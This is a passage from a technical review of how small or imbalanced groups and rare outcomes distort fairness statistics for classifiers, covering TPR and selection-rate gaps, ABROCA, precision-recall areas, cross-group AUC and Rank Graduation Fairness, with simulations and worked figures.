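This pattern doesn't depend on giving every matrix equal weight. If a model has a TPR of .80 in both groups and each group has one positive, the measured gap is zero 68% of the time and 100 percentage points the other 32%. With 14 positives in each group, the gap is zero 19% of the time. When positives are rare, both a zero gap and a very large gap are more likely, so neither is strong evidence about the model.

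The cause is also the number of positives, not their share. A dataset of 5,600 people with the same share of positives (1 in 28) would have 200 positives, and the gap would be exactly zero in only about 0.1% of the possible arrangements. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that using 56 people may exaggerate how often perfect and undefined scores occur. They add that the eight properties hold at any dataset size, but some of the differences become too small to matter in a large dataset.

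### What equal weighting assumes

If every matrix has equal weight, a model is as likely to flag none of a group's positives as half or all of them, and the same is true of the group's negatives. In about half of the matrices, the model flags a larger share of a group's negatives than of its positives. In roughly three quarters, it does no better than guessing for at least one of the two groups, so few people would use it.

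Brzezinski and colleagues recognise this objection, but reply that people disagree about how good a classifier must be, and that a model can make mostly wrong predictions for a while if the process behind the data suddenly changes. Equal weighting also requires fewer assumptions about the model. These are reasons to include bad matrices in the list, but they don't show that such matrices should count as much as plausible ones.

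Equal weighting also treats the two groups as unrelated. In the list, a TPR of .90 for women is as likely to be paired with a TPR of .10 for men as with .90, so the average absolute TPR gap is about 33 points even with unlimited data. A real model usually applies much the same rule to everyone, so its error rates in different groups tend to be similar. The spread that Brzezinski and colleagues describe is not sampling error, so an auditor can't use it to judge how far a measured gap might be from the truth.

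This explains why they found that group sizes matter less than the outcome mix, while Choi and colleagues found that group size matters most. Suppose a test set has one positive woman and a very large number of positive men. If the model's TPR is .80 for both groups, the average absolute gap is 32 points, but it would be almost zero if there were also many positive women. Under equal weighting, the average gap is already 33 points with many positive women and rises to 50 with only one. The differences between groups that equal weighting assumes hide much of the effect of group size.

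### The check on income data

To see whether the properties mattered for real classifiers, Brzezinski and colleagues drew subsets of 1,100 people from the Adult census data, with women and men as the groups and high earners as the positives. They varied the share of positives from 1% to 99% while keeping women at 50%, then varied the share of women while keeping positives at 50%. They trained six common classifiers on two thirds of each subset and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits.

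When the share of positives varied, the accuracy and selection-rate gaps were the most stable. The TPR gap became unstable when positives were rare, and the FPR gap when negatives were rare. The gaps in predictive values were even less stable. When the share of women varied, all six gaps behaved similarly.

Sample sizes explain much of this ranking. Each test set had about 363 people, or roughly 180 of each sex when the groups were equal in size. When 10% were positive, the selection rate for each sex used all 180 people, but the TPR used only the 18 positives. When 1% were positive, the whole subset contained 11 positives, so only three or four were in the test set.

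The classifiers also changed, because their training data had the same imbalance as the test data:

| Share of positives | Random forest: TPR | Random forest: AUC | Logistic regression: TPR | Logistic regression: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | .83 | .83 | .74 | .76 |
| 10% | .30 | .64 | .19 | .59 |
| 1% | .03 | .51 | .04 | .52 |

With 1% positives, both models found almost none of the high earners. A model that labels nobody positive has a selection-rate gap of exactly zero, and if base rates are equal, its accuracy gap is also zero on average. Some of the apparent stability therefore came from models that made almost no positive predictions. The experiment shows the combined effect of training and testing on imbalanced data, but it can't separate the effect on the statistic from the effect on the model.

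The 50 splits also reused the same 1,100 people. With 1% positives, every split divided the same 11 high earners between the training and test data. The spread across splits doesn't include the variation from sampling a different 11, so it probably understates how much the gaps would vary in new data.

The researchers kept base rates equal for women and men. One subset had 55 high earners among 110 women and 495 among 990 men, a base rate of 50% for both. (The paper describes this subset as half women and a tenth high earners, but the counts show the reverse.) Equal base rates were a sensible way to isolate the effect of overall outcome imbalance, but they removed the difference between groups that affects selection rates most.

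### Is statistical parity stable or not?

Statistical parity is one of the two most stable criteria in Brzezinski and colleagues' analysis. Yet a model with a TPR of .80 and an FPR of .10 in both groups has a selection-rate gap of .28 when the groups' base rates are 50% and 10%. Both findings are correct because stability describes the spread of values over all possible confusion matrices, while the gap is the value for a given classifier.

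Averaged over the full list, the selection-rate gap is zero whatever the base rates are, because every matrix has a counterpart of equal weight in which the model gives everyone the opposite label. The opposite of the model above, for example, has a TPR of .20, an FPR of .90 and a selection-rate gap of −.28. An auditor, however, has only one model, usually a better-than-random one, with no opposite to cancel its gap.

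The close match between accuracy and selection rate in the property table also results from equal weighting. If the false positives and true negatives are swapped in both groups, the new selection-rate gap equals the old accuracy gap. Because the list contains both versions with equal weight, the two gaps have identical distributions. For a real model they can differ widely, and in the example above the accuracy gap is −.04.

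"Stable" here is best read as meaning low spread. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) reports a similar pattern for classifiers that predict people's occupations. With a sample of 10,000 people, the test set contained only 41 predicted surgeons, and the TPR gap between women and men changed direction from sample to sample. The selection-rate gap had a variance of about .01, compared with .1 and .2 for the other gaps. The paper therefore recommends the selection-rate gap for small datasets.

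That advice makes sense for an auditor checking whether the model selects women and men at different rates, but it is much less useful for finding a difference in accuracy. A rare label such as "surgeon" keeps both selection rates close to zero, so neither chance nor worse performance for one group can change the gap between them much.

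## Does comparing whole ROC curves avoid the problem?

Comparing whole ROC curves only partly avoids the problem. A base-rate difference can't by itself create a gap between two groups' true ROC curves, but an auditor sees only estimates of those curves, and the estimates are less accurate when a group or an outcome is rare. The estimated area between the two curves, called ABROCA, is also too high on average when the true curves are the same.

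### Why ROC curves look safe

The true positive rate (TPR) depends only on positives, and the false positive rate (FPR) depends only on negatives. Changing the ratio of positives to negatives therefore does not change the true ROC curve, provided that the distribution of scores within each outcome stays the same.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulation to test whether class imbalance changes AUC. They drew 10,000 scores at a time from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean was 0 for negatives and 0.5, 1 or 1.5 for positives, with higher values representing better classifiers. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's median AUC was the same whether the ratio of positives to negatives was 1:1, 1:9 or 1:99.

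The estimates do become less precise, though, because the number of positives falls from 5,000 at 1:1 to 100 at 1:99. For the middle classifier, which has a true AUC of .76, the standard error of the AUC rises from about .005 to .024.

The proviso about score distributions also matters. Richardson and colleagues varied the number of negatives in the test data for a real model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding negatives at random had no effect on the AUC, but adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised it. If a model has an AUC of .80 and someone doubles the number of negatives by adding cases that score below every positive, the model ranks all the new pairs correctly and the AUC rises to .90. The same thing could happen to one group in an audit. Suppose the healthy women in a test set are patients whose doctors suspected a disease, while the healthy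 men came in for routine check-ups. The men's AUC will probably be higher because their negatives are easier to recognise. Two groups' ROC curves can also differ because the groups have different mixes of risk, even when the test data represent the population perfectly.

Identical curves don't guarantee identical error rates, either. If a model gives every woman a score that is .1 too high, it still ranks women in the same order, so their ROC curve doesn't change. But at a threshold shared with men, the model will label too many women positive. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in models that predict whether students will answer their next maths question correctly. At a threshold of .5, the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps between students eligible for free school meals and other students was about .09, while their AUCs differed by only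 about .02. The eligible students answered correctly less often, so the models probably gave them lower scores overall.

### What ABROCA measures

Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced ABROCA to audit models that predict which students will drop out of online courses. A course might use the same predictions to send cheap reminder emails and to offer expensive tutoring, with a different threshold for each, so they wanted a statistic that covered every threshold. They defined it as:

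ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(*t*) − ROC₂(*t*)| d*t*

Here ROC₁(*t*) is the first group's TPR when its FPR is *t*. ABROCA is therefore the average gap in TPR between the groups when their FPRs are equal, which may require a different threshold for each group. (The paper calls *t* a threshold, but the area between the curves is an integral over the FPR. It also gives ABROCA's practical range as .5 to 1, apparently by mistake. If neither curve falls below the diagonal, ABROCA can't exceed .5.)

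ABROCA uses the absolute value of the gap between two ROC curves so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel when the curves cross. Richardson and colleagues describe two classifiers whose curves cross. The first spreads positives' scores evenly between 0 and 1 and gives most negatives low scores, so its TPR at an FPR of *t* is *t*^(1/4). The second spreads negatives' scores evenly and gives most positives high scores, so its TPR is 1 − (1 − *t*)⁴. If these were one model's curves for two groups, both AUCs would be .80 and their difference would be zero. But at an FPR of .10, the model would find 56% of positives in the first group and 34% in the second, while at an FPR of .50 it would find 84% and 94%. ABROCA for these curves is .09.

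ABROCA can never be smaller than the absolute difference in AUC. The AUC difference is the integral of ROC₁(*t*) − ROC₂(*t*), in which positive and negative stretches cancel. Taking the absolute value first prevents the cancellation, so:

|AUC₁ − AUC₂| = |∫₀¹ (ROC₁(*t*) − ROC₂(*t*)) d*t*| ≤ ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(*t*) − ROC₂(*t*)| d*t* = ABROCA

ABROCA equals the absolute difference in AUC when the curves don't cross. If the groups' true curves coincide, the true ABROCA is zero, but any difference between the estimated curves, at any FPR and in either direction, makes the estimate positive.

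### How large is ABROCA when nothing is wrong?

Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured this effect by simulating two groups with the same true curve. They drew negatives' scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and positives' scores from one with a mean of *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random positive and a random negative then has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turning this around gives the separation needed for any AUC:

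*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

An AUC of .80 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.19. Borchers and Baker took the conversion from Salgado's (2018) *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*.

They trained a logistic regression model on 80% of each simulated dataset, with the score as its only predictor, and calculated ABROCA on the other 20%. They repeated this 1,000 times at each sample size, with equal numbers in each group and of each outcome:

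| People in the test set | Median ABROCA | Mean minus median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | .08 | .01 |
| 500 | .04 | .004 |
| 1,000 | .03 | .003 |

The true value was zero throughout. The positive figures in the last column show that the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. With 100 people, the middle 95% of results started at .03, so a researcher who treated that range as a confidence interval would have concluded that the model was biased.

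Borchers and Baker suggest that over 1,000 test cases, in balanced groups, is enough. But the median ABROCA of .03 at 1,000 cases is as large as many published values. Gardner and colleagues reported average ABROCAs of .018 to .035 for their five dropout models, although their test sets were much larger.

The ROC curves would have been identical if the researchers had skipped the training and used the predictor, *x*, as the score. A logistic regression with one predictor converts *x* into the probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *bx*)). If *b* is positive, people with higher values of *x* always get higher probabilities, and a ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. The model also ignores group membership, so it converts everyone's *x* in the same way. The simulation therefore separates error in measuring a model from any effect of imbalance on how well the model learns. Borchers and Baker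 leave the effect of oversampling rare cases to future work, but oversampling the training data couldn't change these curves, because it would alter only *a* and *b*.

The results also agree with theory. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) restates a result by Hsieh and Turnbull (1996) for the error in an estimated curve. In a group with *m* positives and *n* negatives, the variance of the estimated TPR at an FPR of *t* is approximately:

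TPR × (1 − TPR)/*m* + slope² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*n*

The first term is the usual sampling error in a TPR. The second arises because the auditor also has to use the negatives to estimate which threshold gives an FPR of *t*. An error in that threshold changes the TPR more where the curve is steep.

With 1,000 people, each group has 250 positives and 250 negatives. At an FPR of .10, the true TPR is .46 and the slope of the curve is 2.26, so the variance of each group's estimated TPR is (.249 + .461)/250, or .0028. Doubling this for two groups and taking the square root gives a standard error of .075 for the gap. The average absolute gap is about .80 times that, or 6 percentage points. At an FPR of .50, where the curve is flatter, the average gap is 3 points. Averaging over all FPRs gives an expected ABROCA of .031. The same calculation gives .044 for 500 people and .098 for 100, close to the simulated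 averages.

### What imbalance adds

Borchers and Baker then split the groups 90/10, the outcomes 90/10, or both, and compared the results with an even split of each. When the true curves were the same, either kind of imbalance made ABROCA more skewed towards high values, and chance produced the highest values when both were present. The researchers show these results as histograms. (The text gives the total sample for these runs as 3,000 and the caption gives it as 5,000, so the test sets had either 600 or 1,000 people.)

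The variance formula can put approximate numbers on the pattern. These are for a test set of 1,000 people and a true AUC of .80 in both groups:

| | Average ABROCA | Average signed AUC difference | Standard error of the AUC difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split evenly | .031 | 0 | .028 |
| Groups split 90/10 | .051 | 0 | .046 |
| Outcomes split 90/10 | .051 | 0 | .046 |
| Both split 90/10 | .085 | 0 | .077 |

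With 600 people instead, the ABROCA figures and standard errors would be about 30% larger. The two middle rows match because both datasets contain two sets of about 50 people and two of about 450. The small sets are the smaller group's positives and negatives when the groups are unequal, and the people with the rarer outcome in each group when the outcomes are unequal. The figures in the last row are rough because the smaller group has only about ten people with the rarer outcome.

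Whether positives or negatives are rare makes no difference in this model, because both have the same spread of scores. By contrast, the TPR gap becomes less reliable only when positives are rare.

Chance may also have contributed to the differences between courses in the study that introduced ABROCA. Gardner and colleagues tested five models on 44 online courses, inferring students' genders from their names. For all five models, ABROCA was significantly larger in courses with a very high share of men or with less than about 45% men. The researchers suggested that models trained on highly imbalanced data may be more prone to unequal performance. But sampling error alone would also produce larger values in imbalanced courses, whatever model was used. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the average course had about 25,000 students in its test data, and at that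 size, with genders and outcomes evenly split, chance would have given an ABROCA below .01. Chance would have given higher values in smaller or more imbalanced courses, though, and the paper didn't compare its results with what chance would produce.

Dang and colleagues made that comparison. Across all questions, ABROCA for students eligible for free school meals was .018 for three of their four models and .023 for the fourth, AKT. With over 250,000 predictions for eligible students, values this large were very unlikely to be due to chance. But when the researchers divided AKT's predictions among 195 maths skills and shuffled the group labels within each skill, the median ABROCA was also .018. An ABROCA of .018 was therefore good evidence of a difference in the full dataset, but a typical chance result for a single skill.

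The real labels gave a median of .029 across skills, so chance didn't account for all of it. But the shuffling treated each student's answers as independent, which probably understated the chance level somewhat.

Bootstrap intervals don't remove the upward bias. Dang and colleagues also audited models on Open University data, comparing students from poorer areas with those from areas of middling deprivation. One model had an ABROCA of .004, but its 95% bootstrap interval ran from .005 to .016, entirely above the estimate. As with the variance across groups, each resample adds to the noise already in the data, so the researchers don't treat an interval that excludes zero as evidence that a model is biased.

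### When there is a real difference

Borchers and Baker also simulated real differences, keeping one group's AUC at .80 and setting the other's to .79, .75, .70, .60 or .50. As the samples grew, ABROCA approached the true difference in AUC. The true ABROCA equals that difference here because normal score distributions with equal spreads produce ROC curves that don't cross.

The skew was greatest when the AUCs were equal, had nearly disappeared at a difference of .20, and was slightly negative at .30. When the true curves are far apart, the estimated curves rarely cross, so ABROCA is nearly the same as the AUC difference and can be too low as easily as too high. When the true curves are close together, errors in either direction make ABROCA larger. A true difference of .01 is therefore very hard to detect in a test set of 1,000, where the median ABROCA is .03 even when there is no true difference.

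Imbalance makes even a large difference hard to measure. Borchers and Baker found that, with a true gap of .20, the distribution of ABROCA flattened when both groups and outcomes were imbalanced. In a test set of 1,000 with the less accurate group making up a tenth, the standard error of the AUC difference would be about .10, compared with .03 if everything were evenly split. An auditor could easily measure the .20 gap as .10 or .30.

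Borchers and Baker point out that the reason to use ABROCA rather than the AUC difference is to find curves that cross despite having similar AUCs, which is exactly when chance makes curves cross. The two crossing curves in the earlier example had a true ABROCA of .09, while two identical curves give an average of .085 in the most imbalanced row of the table above.

Their simulation can't show how well ABROCA separates real crossings from accidental ones, because it contained no real crossings. It also assumed normally distributed scores, and the researchers warn that other distributions, missing data and selection effects could change the results. Borchers (2025) later proposed a randomization test for ABROCA in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, but the test had low power when groups or outcomes were imbalanced.

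### Using the signed AUC difference

The signed difference between two groups' AUCs is right on average, so it doesn't have ABROCA's upward bias. Each group's observed AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs that the model puts in the right order, and its expected value is the true AUC as long as the group has at least one such pair.

The signed AUC difference can still be badly wrong in any one audit. When both groups and outcomes are split 90/10 in a test set of 1,000, its standard error is .077, so about one audit in twenty will show a gap of .15 or more between groups with the same true AUC. Choi and colleagues' simulations with groups of ten produced even larger gaps. Dropping the sign also brings back some of the bias. The average absolute AUC difference is .022 when both splits are even and .061 when both are 90/10, though these are still lower than ABROCA's .031 and .085.

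Unlike ABROCA, the signed AUC difference also shows which group the model ranks less accurately. In the main comparisons by Dang and colleagues, ABROCA added almost no information beyond the AUC difference. For free school meals on the maths data and for gender on the Open University data, ABROCA was within about .001 of the size of the AUC difference for all four models, so the curves hardly crossed.

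When the curves cross, an auditor can compare the groups over the range of FPRs that matters in practice. Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUC, which covers only part of the curve, when users care mainly about the highest-scoring cases. In the crossing example, the model's average TPR at FPRs of up to .10 is .45 for the first group and .18 for the second, a large signed gap that is absent from the full AUCs. However, the curve is usually steep in this range, so the estimates are less precise. The auditor also needs to choose the range before looking at the curves, because picking the range where the estimated curves are furthest apart will nearly always produce a gap.

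## Are precision-recall curves and other score-based statistics less affected?

Precision-recall curves and other score-based statistics are mostly no less affected. The area under the precision-recall curve depends directly on a group's base rate, which makes it a worse choice than the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for comparing groups. Cross-group AUC detects a problem that the AUC within each group misses, but when base rates differ, even a correct score can produce a large gap in cross-group AUC. Rank Graduation Fairness, a measure from 2026, depends on group sizes, although its accompanying test corrects for them.

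### The area under the precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for the true positive rate (TPR), at every threshold. An auditor can compute the area under it by going down the ranking from the highest score and averaging the precision at each positive case. In the earlier example of seven people, the positives rank first, third and fifth. The precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the area is .76.

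If a model's scores contain no information about the outcome, its precision equals the base rate at every threshold, so the area under its precision-recall curve equals the base rate too. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses this value as the baseline for a model that cannot rank. Such a model has an area of .50 in a group where half the people are positive and .10 in a group where a tenth are.

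Useful models have the same problem. The two crossing ROC curves in the ABROCA example both had an AUC of .80. Converting them to precision-recall curves with the odds formula gives these areas:

| ROC curve | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Steep at low scores of FPR: TPR = FPR^(1/4) | .84 | .53 |
| Less steep at the start: TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)⁴ | .74 | .25 |

Two groups with identical ROC curves would differ by .31 in the top row and by .49 in the bottom row. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar example with 100 positives and the same score distributions throughout. Adding negatives until the base rate fell from 50% to 5% cut the area under the precision-recall curve from .918 to .463.

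Group size matters too, because the baseline equals the base rate only in large samples. If one person in a group of ten is positive and the scores are random, that person is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth. The average area is then (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or .29, although the base rate is .10. In a test set of 1,000 people with 10% women and a base rate of 10% for both sexes, random scores give an average area of .138 for women and .106 for men. The signed difference between the two precision-recall areas is therefore biased here, unlike the signed difference between two AUCs.

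### Correcting for the base rate

One correction is to divide the area under the precision-recall curve by the base rate. *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a dataset of heart recordings, describes an area of .60 for a diagnosis with 5% prevalence as 12 times better than random. This is reasonable for one diagnosis, but it doesn't make groups comparable, because the highest possible ratio falls as the base rate rises. With a base rate of 50%, even a perfect model is only twice as good as random. In the top row of the table, the ratios are 1.7 and 5.3, so the group that looked worse now looks much better.

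Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups of patients, warn that precision-recall areas aren't meaningfully comparable when base rates differ. They offer the precision-recall-gain curve, which Flach and colleagues proposed, as an alternative. It rescales both axes using the base rate *p*:

precision gain = (precision − *p*)/((1 − *p*) × precision)

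recall gain = (recall − *p*)/((1 − *p*) × recall)

Substituting the odds formula into the first line gives 1 − FPR/TPR, which doesn't contain the base rate. A useless model therefore has a precision gain of zero in any group. But the recall gain still depends on the base rate, and so does the area under the gain curve. For the ROC curve in the top row of the table, that area is .625 at a base rate of 50% and .945 at 10%. Only the measure's baseline is independent of the base rate, although Sutariya and Petersen describe the measure itself as independent.

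They also found that the area can be undefined in small groups. The gain curve starts where recall equals the base rate, *m*/*n* for a group of *n* people with *m* positives. If the highest-scoring person is a positive, recall is 1/*m* at the first threshold. This exceeds the base rate whenever *m*² is less than *n*, as in a group of 100 with fewer than ten positives. The toolbox therefore includes a partial area that starts further along the curve.

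### Choosing models by precision-recall area

Developers often use the area under the precision-recall curve to choose between models when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this can make the chosen model less accurate for groups with low base rates. That gap would be a real difference in accuracy, not a measurement error.

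Their argument starts from how each statistic weights mistakes. The AUC is 1 minus the average false positive rate (FPR), taking each positive's score in turn as the threshold. The precision-recall area uses the same FPRs but divides each by the share of people who score above that positive, then multiplies the average by the share of negatives. A false positive near the top of the ranking therefore counts for more in the precision-recall area than in the AUC.

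In the seven-person example, a negative ranks immediately above a positive twice, at ranks 2 and 3 and again at ranks 4 and 5. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from .75 to .83. Swapping the higher pair raises the precision-recall area by .11, but swapping the lower pair raises it by only .05.

Correcting a mistake higher in the ranking usually raises the area under the precision-recall curve more than correcting a lower one. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always does, but there are exceptions. Suppose a model ranks four negatives first, then six positives, then one negative and finally one positive. Moving the first positive up one place raises the precision at that positive from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of .050. Moving the last positive up one place raises its precision from 7/12 to 7/11, a gain of .053. The gain depends on precision as well as rank, so the rule can fail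 when the highest-scoring people are mostly negative.

If a group's scores are calibrated and its base rate is low, few of its members can have high scores. With a base rate of 1%, for example, at most 2% can score above .5, because otherwise more than 1% of the group would have to be positive. Fixing mistakes among high scores usually increases the area under the precision-recall curve most. McDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that as one group's base rate approaches zero, the most valuable mistake to fix will almost certainly involve only members of the other group.

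They tested this on simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and an AUC of about .85. In one experiment with 200 people in each group, they corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps. They picked mistakes at random to imitate selection by AUC, and always picked the highest-scoring mistake to imitate selection by precision-recall area. Selection by AUC improved both groups about equally, while selection by precision-recall area favoured the group with more positives. However, the experiment doesn't test the theorem, because always picking the highest-scoring mistake assumes that the theorem is true.

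A second experiment didn't have this weakness. It repeatedly shuffled nearby scores at random and kept whichever version had the best AUC or the best area under the precision-recall curve. After 25 rounds of selecting by precision-recall area, AUC had fallen in the group with fewer positives, whereas selecting by AUC raised it in both groups. The pattern held across 20 simulated datasets, but each group had only 100 people, so a base rate of 1% means a single positive.

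The results on real data were weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race in each. They made the groups equal in size and varied the training weights to produce models that favoured different groups. They then tested whether a higher overall area under the precision-recall curve went with a larger AUC gap in favour of the group with more positives, and whether this link was stronger than the one for overall AUC.

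The extra favouritism was stronger where base rates differed most, but the results were mixed elsewhere. Across the eight comparisons, its rank correlation with the base-rate disparity was .905 (*p* = .002). Eight comparisons from four datasets are not much evidence, and they aren't fully independent. The paper also describes the disparity as a gap in one place and a ratio in another, and the two rank the comparisons differently. In the bar exam data, 96.5% of one racial group and 77.2% of the other passed, which is one of the largest gaps but one of the smaller ratios.

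Researchers still disagree about which statistic to use when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve was better under class imbalance, 167 of them without a citation. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still recommends the curve when positives are rare, because a low FPR can hide many false positives. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, an FPR of 1% means 99 false positives. This is a good reason to report precision, but it doesn't justify comparing precision-recall areas between groups with different base rates. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) objects that the area mixes a model's ability to separate outcomes with an implicit judgement about how much each kind of error matters.

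### Cross-group AUC

As the ROC section showed, the AUC within each group can't show whether one group's scores are too high or too low. For example, Sutariya and Petersen tested a model on chest X-rays and found that the true negative rate for the label "No finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but the AUC did not.

An auditor can detect this by comparing people across groups. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) defines cross-group AUC as the chance that a random positive from one group outranks a random negative from the other. This gives two figures, one for each group's positives, and the cross-group gap is the difference between them.

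Suppose scores are normally distributed and the AUC is .80 for both women and men. If the model adds half a standard deviation to every woman's score, neither AUC changes. But positive women now outrank negative men 88% of the time, while positive men outrank negative women only 69% of the time.

Kallus and Zhou found a gap of this kind in a logistic regression model that they trained on COMPAS data. They treated not reoffending as the positive outcome, so a high score was favourable. The AUC was slightly higher for black defendants (.74) than for white defendants (.70). But the model ranked black defendants who didn't reoffend above white defendants who did in only 60% of pairs, while it ranked white defendants who didn't reoffend above black defendants who did in 81%. An algorithm designed to optimise ranking produced almost the same gap.

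For fixed score distributions, neither group size nor base rate affects the true cross-group AUCs. But a calibrated score must reflect base rates, which can create a gap by itself. In the earlier flu example, 50% of nursery staff and 10% of office workers have flu, and fever is equally informative in both groups. If the model uses only fever, both cross-group AUCs are .85. If it also uses people's jobs and gives everyone their true risk, nursery staff with flu outrank office workers without it 98% of the time, but office workers with flu outrank nursery staff without it only 72% of the time. The AUC within each group is still .85.

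The gap in the COMPAS data may therefore partly reflect different reoffending rates, especially since Kallus and Zhou report that their scores were well calibrated for both groups. They acknowledge that calling the gap unfair assumes people with the same outcome should face similar risks of being misranked, whatever their group's base rate. Someone who accepts that assumption can object to the gap, but the gap isn't evidence that the model separates outcomes less well in one group.

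Base rates also affect the AUC for the whole dataset. Kallus and Zhou show that this overall AUC is an average of the two within-group AUCs and the two cross-group AUCs, each weighted by its share of all positive–negative pairs. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 10%. The first group has 5/6 of the positives and the second has 9/14 of the negatives, so 54% of the pairs combine a positive from the first group with a negative from the second. A score that ranked everyone in the first group above everyone in the second, and ranked people at random within each group, would have an overall AUC of .74. A high overall AUC can therefore partly reflect how well the score separates the groups.

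Cross-group comparisons don't reduce sampling error either. They use the same four sets of people as the within-group AUCs, but pair them differently. In a test set of 1,000 people with groups and outcomes both split 90/10 and normally distributed scores, the standard error is about .08 for both the cross-group gap and the ordinary AUC difference when every true AUC is .80.

### Rank Graduation Fairness

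Rank Graduation Fairness (RGF) is the fairness index that Dalia Atif and Paolo Giudici proposed in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*. It needs no threshold, and the calculation has five steps:

1. Measure each person's error as the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 0 or 1.
2. Rank everyone together from the smallest error to the largest.
3. For each group, plot its running total of errors as a share of the whole dataset's total error.
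4. Each curve ends at the group's share of the total error. Add the remainder in a straight line, so that every curve ends at 1.
5. Divide the area between the two groups' curves by a measure of how unequal errors are across the whole dataset. RGF is 1 minus the result, so 1 means that the curves are identical.

The divisor in the last step is the area between two curves. The first is a Lorenz curve, *L*(*t*), which gives the share of total error that comes from the fraction *t* of people with the smallest errors. The second gives the share that comes from the fraction *t* with the largest errors.

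The problem is in the fourth step. Suppose that errors have nothing to do with group membership, and that group *g* makes up a share π_g of the data. Its expected running total is π_g*L*(*t*), and the straight-line addition is (1 − π_g)*t*. Subtracting the same expression for group *h* gives the expected difference between their curves:

(π_g − π_h) × (*L*(*t*) − *t*)

This is zero only if the groups are the same size or everyone has the same error. The divisor is twice the area between *L*(*t*) and the diagonal, so the expected disparity is half the difference between the groups' shares. With a 90/10 split between the groups, the expected disparity is .40, so a model that treats everyone alike gets an RGF of .60.

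The paper's test for groups of unequal size subtracts this amount at every point, a step called centring. The centred statistic is the sum of the squared remainders, which Atif and Giudici compared with the results of 2,000 shuffles.

Their simulation had 5,000 loan applicants, whose group membership was unrelated to anything else. The researchers tested the classifiers on 30% of the applicants, including about 150 from the minority. In the unfair condition, they added noise to the minority's predictions with a standard deviation of 2.2 on the log-odds scale. Noise of this size would typically move a prediction of .95 to somewhere between .68 and .99.

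| Classifier | Condition | Average error (majority, minority) | RGF | Centred statistic | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Fair | .057, .052 | .59 | 0.16 | .70 |
| | Unfair | .057, .110 | .72 | 14.16 | .0009 |
| Random forest | Fair | .059, .052 | .58 | 0.27 | .62 |
| | Unfair | .059, .112 | .70 | 12.32 | .0005 |
| Gradient boosting | Fair | .054, .044 | .58 | 0.51 | .53 |
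| | Unfair | .054, .096 | .68 | 9.33 | .007 |
| Neural network | Fair | .284, .285 | .60 | 0.03 | .79 |
| | Unfair | .284, .369 | .80 | 10.16 | .0005 |

The fair models score close to the predicted .60. The unfair models score higher because their group curves are closer together, which RGF treats as greater fairness. A group's curve lies further below the diagonal when the group accounts for more of the total error or when its errors rank higher. In the fair condition, the majority accounts for about 90% of the error, so its curve lies much further below the diagonal than the minority's. In logistic regression, noise doubled the minority's errors and raised its share of the total from 9% to 18%, which moved its curve down toward the majority's.

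Centring removes the effect of group size but not of base rates. This simulation couldn't show the effect of base rates because both groups had the same expected outcomes. Atif and Giudici also applied their test to 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State and found a significant disparity for all four classifiers. Lenders had declined 18.4% of all applicants, and 24.2% of those left after the researchers dropped majority applicants at random to equalise the group sizes. These figures imply rejection rates of about 17% for the majority and 31% for the minority. A model that gave every applicant the same 18% chance of rejection would have an average error of .29 for the majority and .38 for the minority. With this many applicants, the test would find a significant disparity even though the model treated everyone identically.

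Group size may also have affected the paper's explanation of the disparity. When the researchers removed loan purpose from the models, RGF rose for all four classifiers, and they concluded that removing it improved fairness. But the centred statistic, which corrects for group size, also rose for all four, from 19 to 41 for the random forest and from 79 to 137 for logistic regression. This means that, after the correction, the groups' errors were further apart without loan purpose than with it.

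## What happens when imbalance in the training data changes the model itself?

Imbalance in the training data can make the model less accurate for the smaller group. This difference in accuracy is real, so a larger or better-balanced test set won't remove it. But a group's small share of the training data often does little harm, and a common correction for imbalance can narrow a fairness gap mainly by making the model miss more cases in one group.

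### Why training favours the larger group

Training usually minimises the average error, or "loss", over everyone in the training data. A group that makes up 10% of the data supplies 10% of the terms in that average, so when fitting one group better means fitting another worse, training favours the larger group.

Suppose that half of the people in each group are ill, half have a cough and half, independently, have a rash. In the larger group, 80% of people with a cough are ill, compared with 20% of those without, and a rash is uninformative. In the smaller group, the rash is informative and the cough isn't. A linear model that doesn't know anyone's group has to use one rule for both. With unlimited training data, least squares gives these results:

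| Training data | Weight on cough : rash | AUC, larger group | AUC, smaller group |
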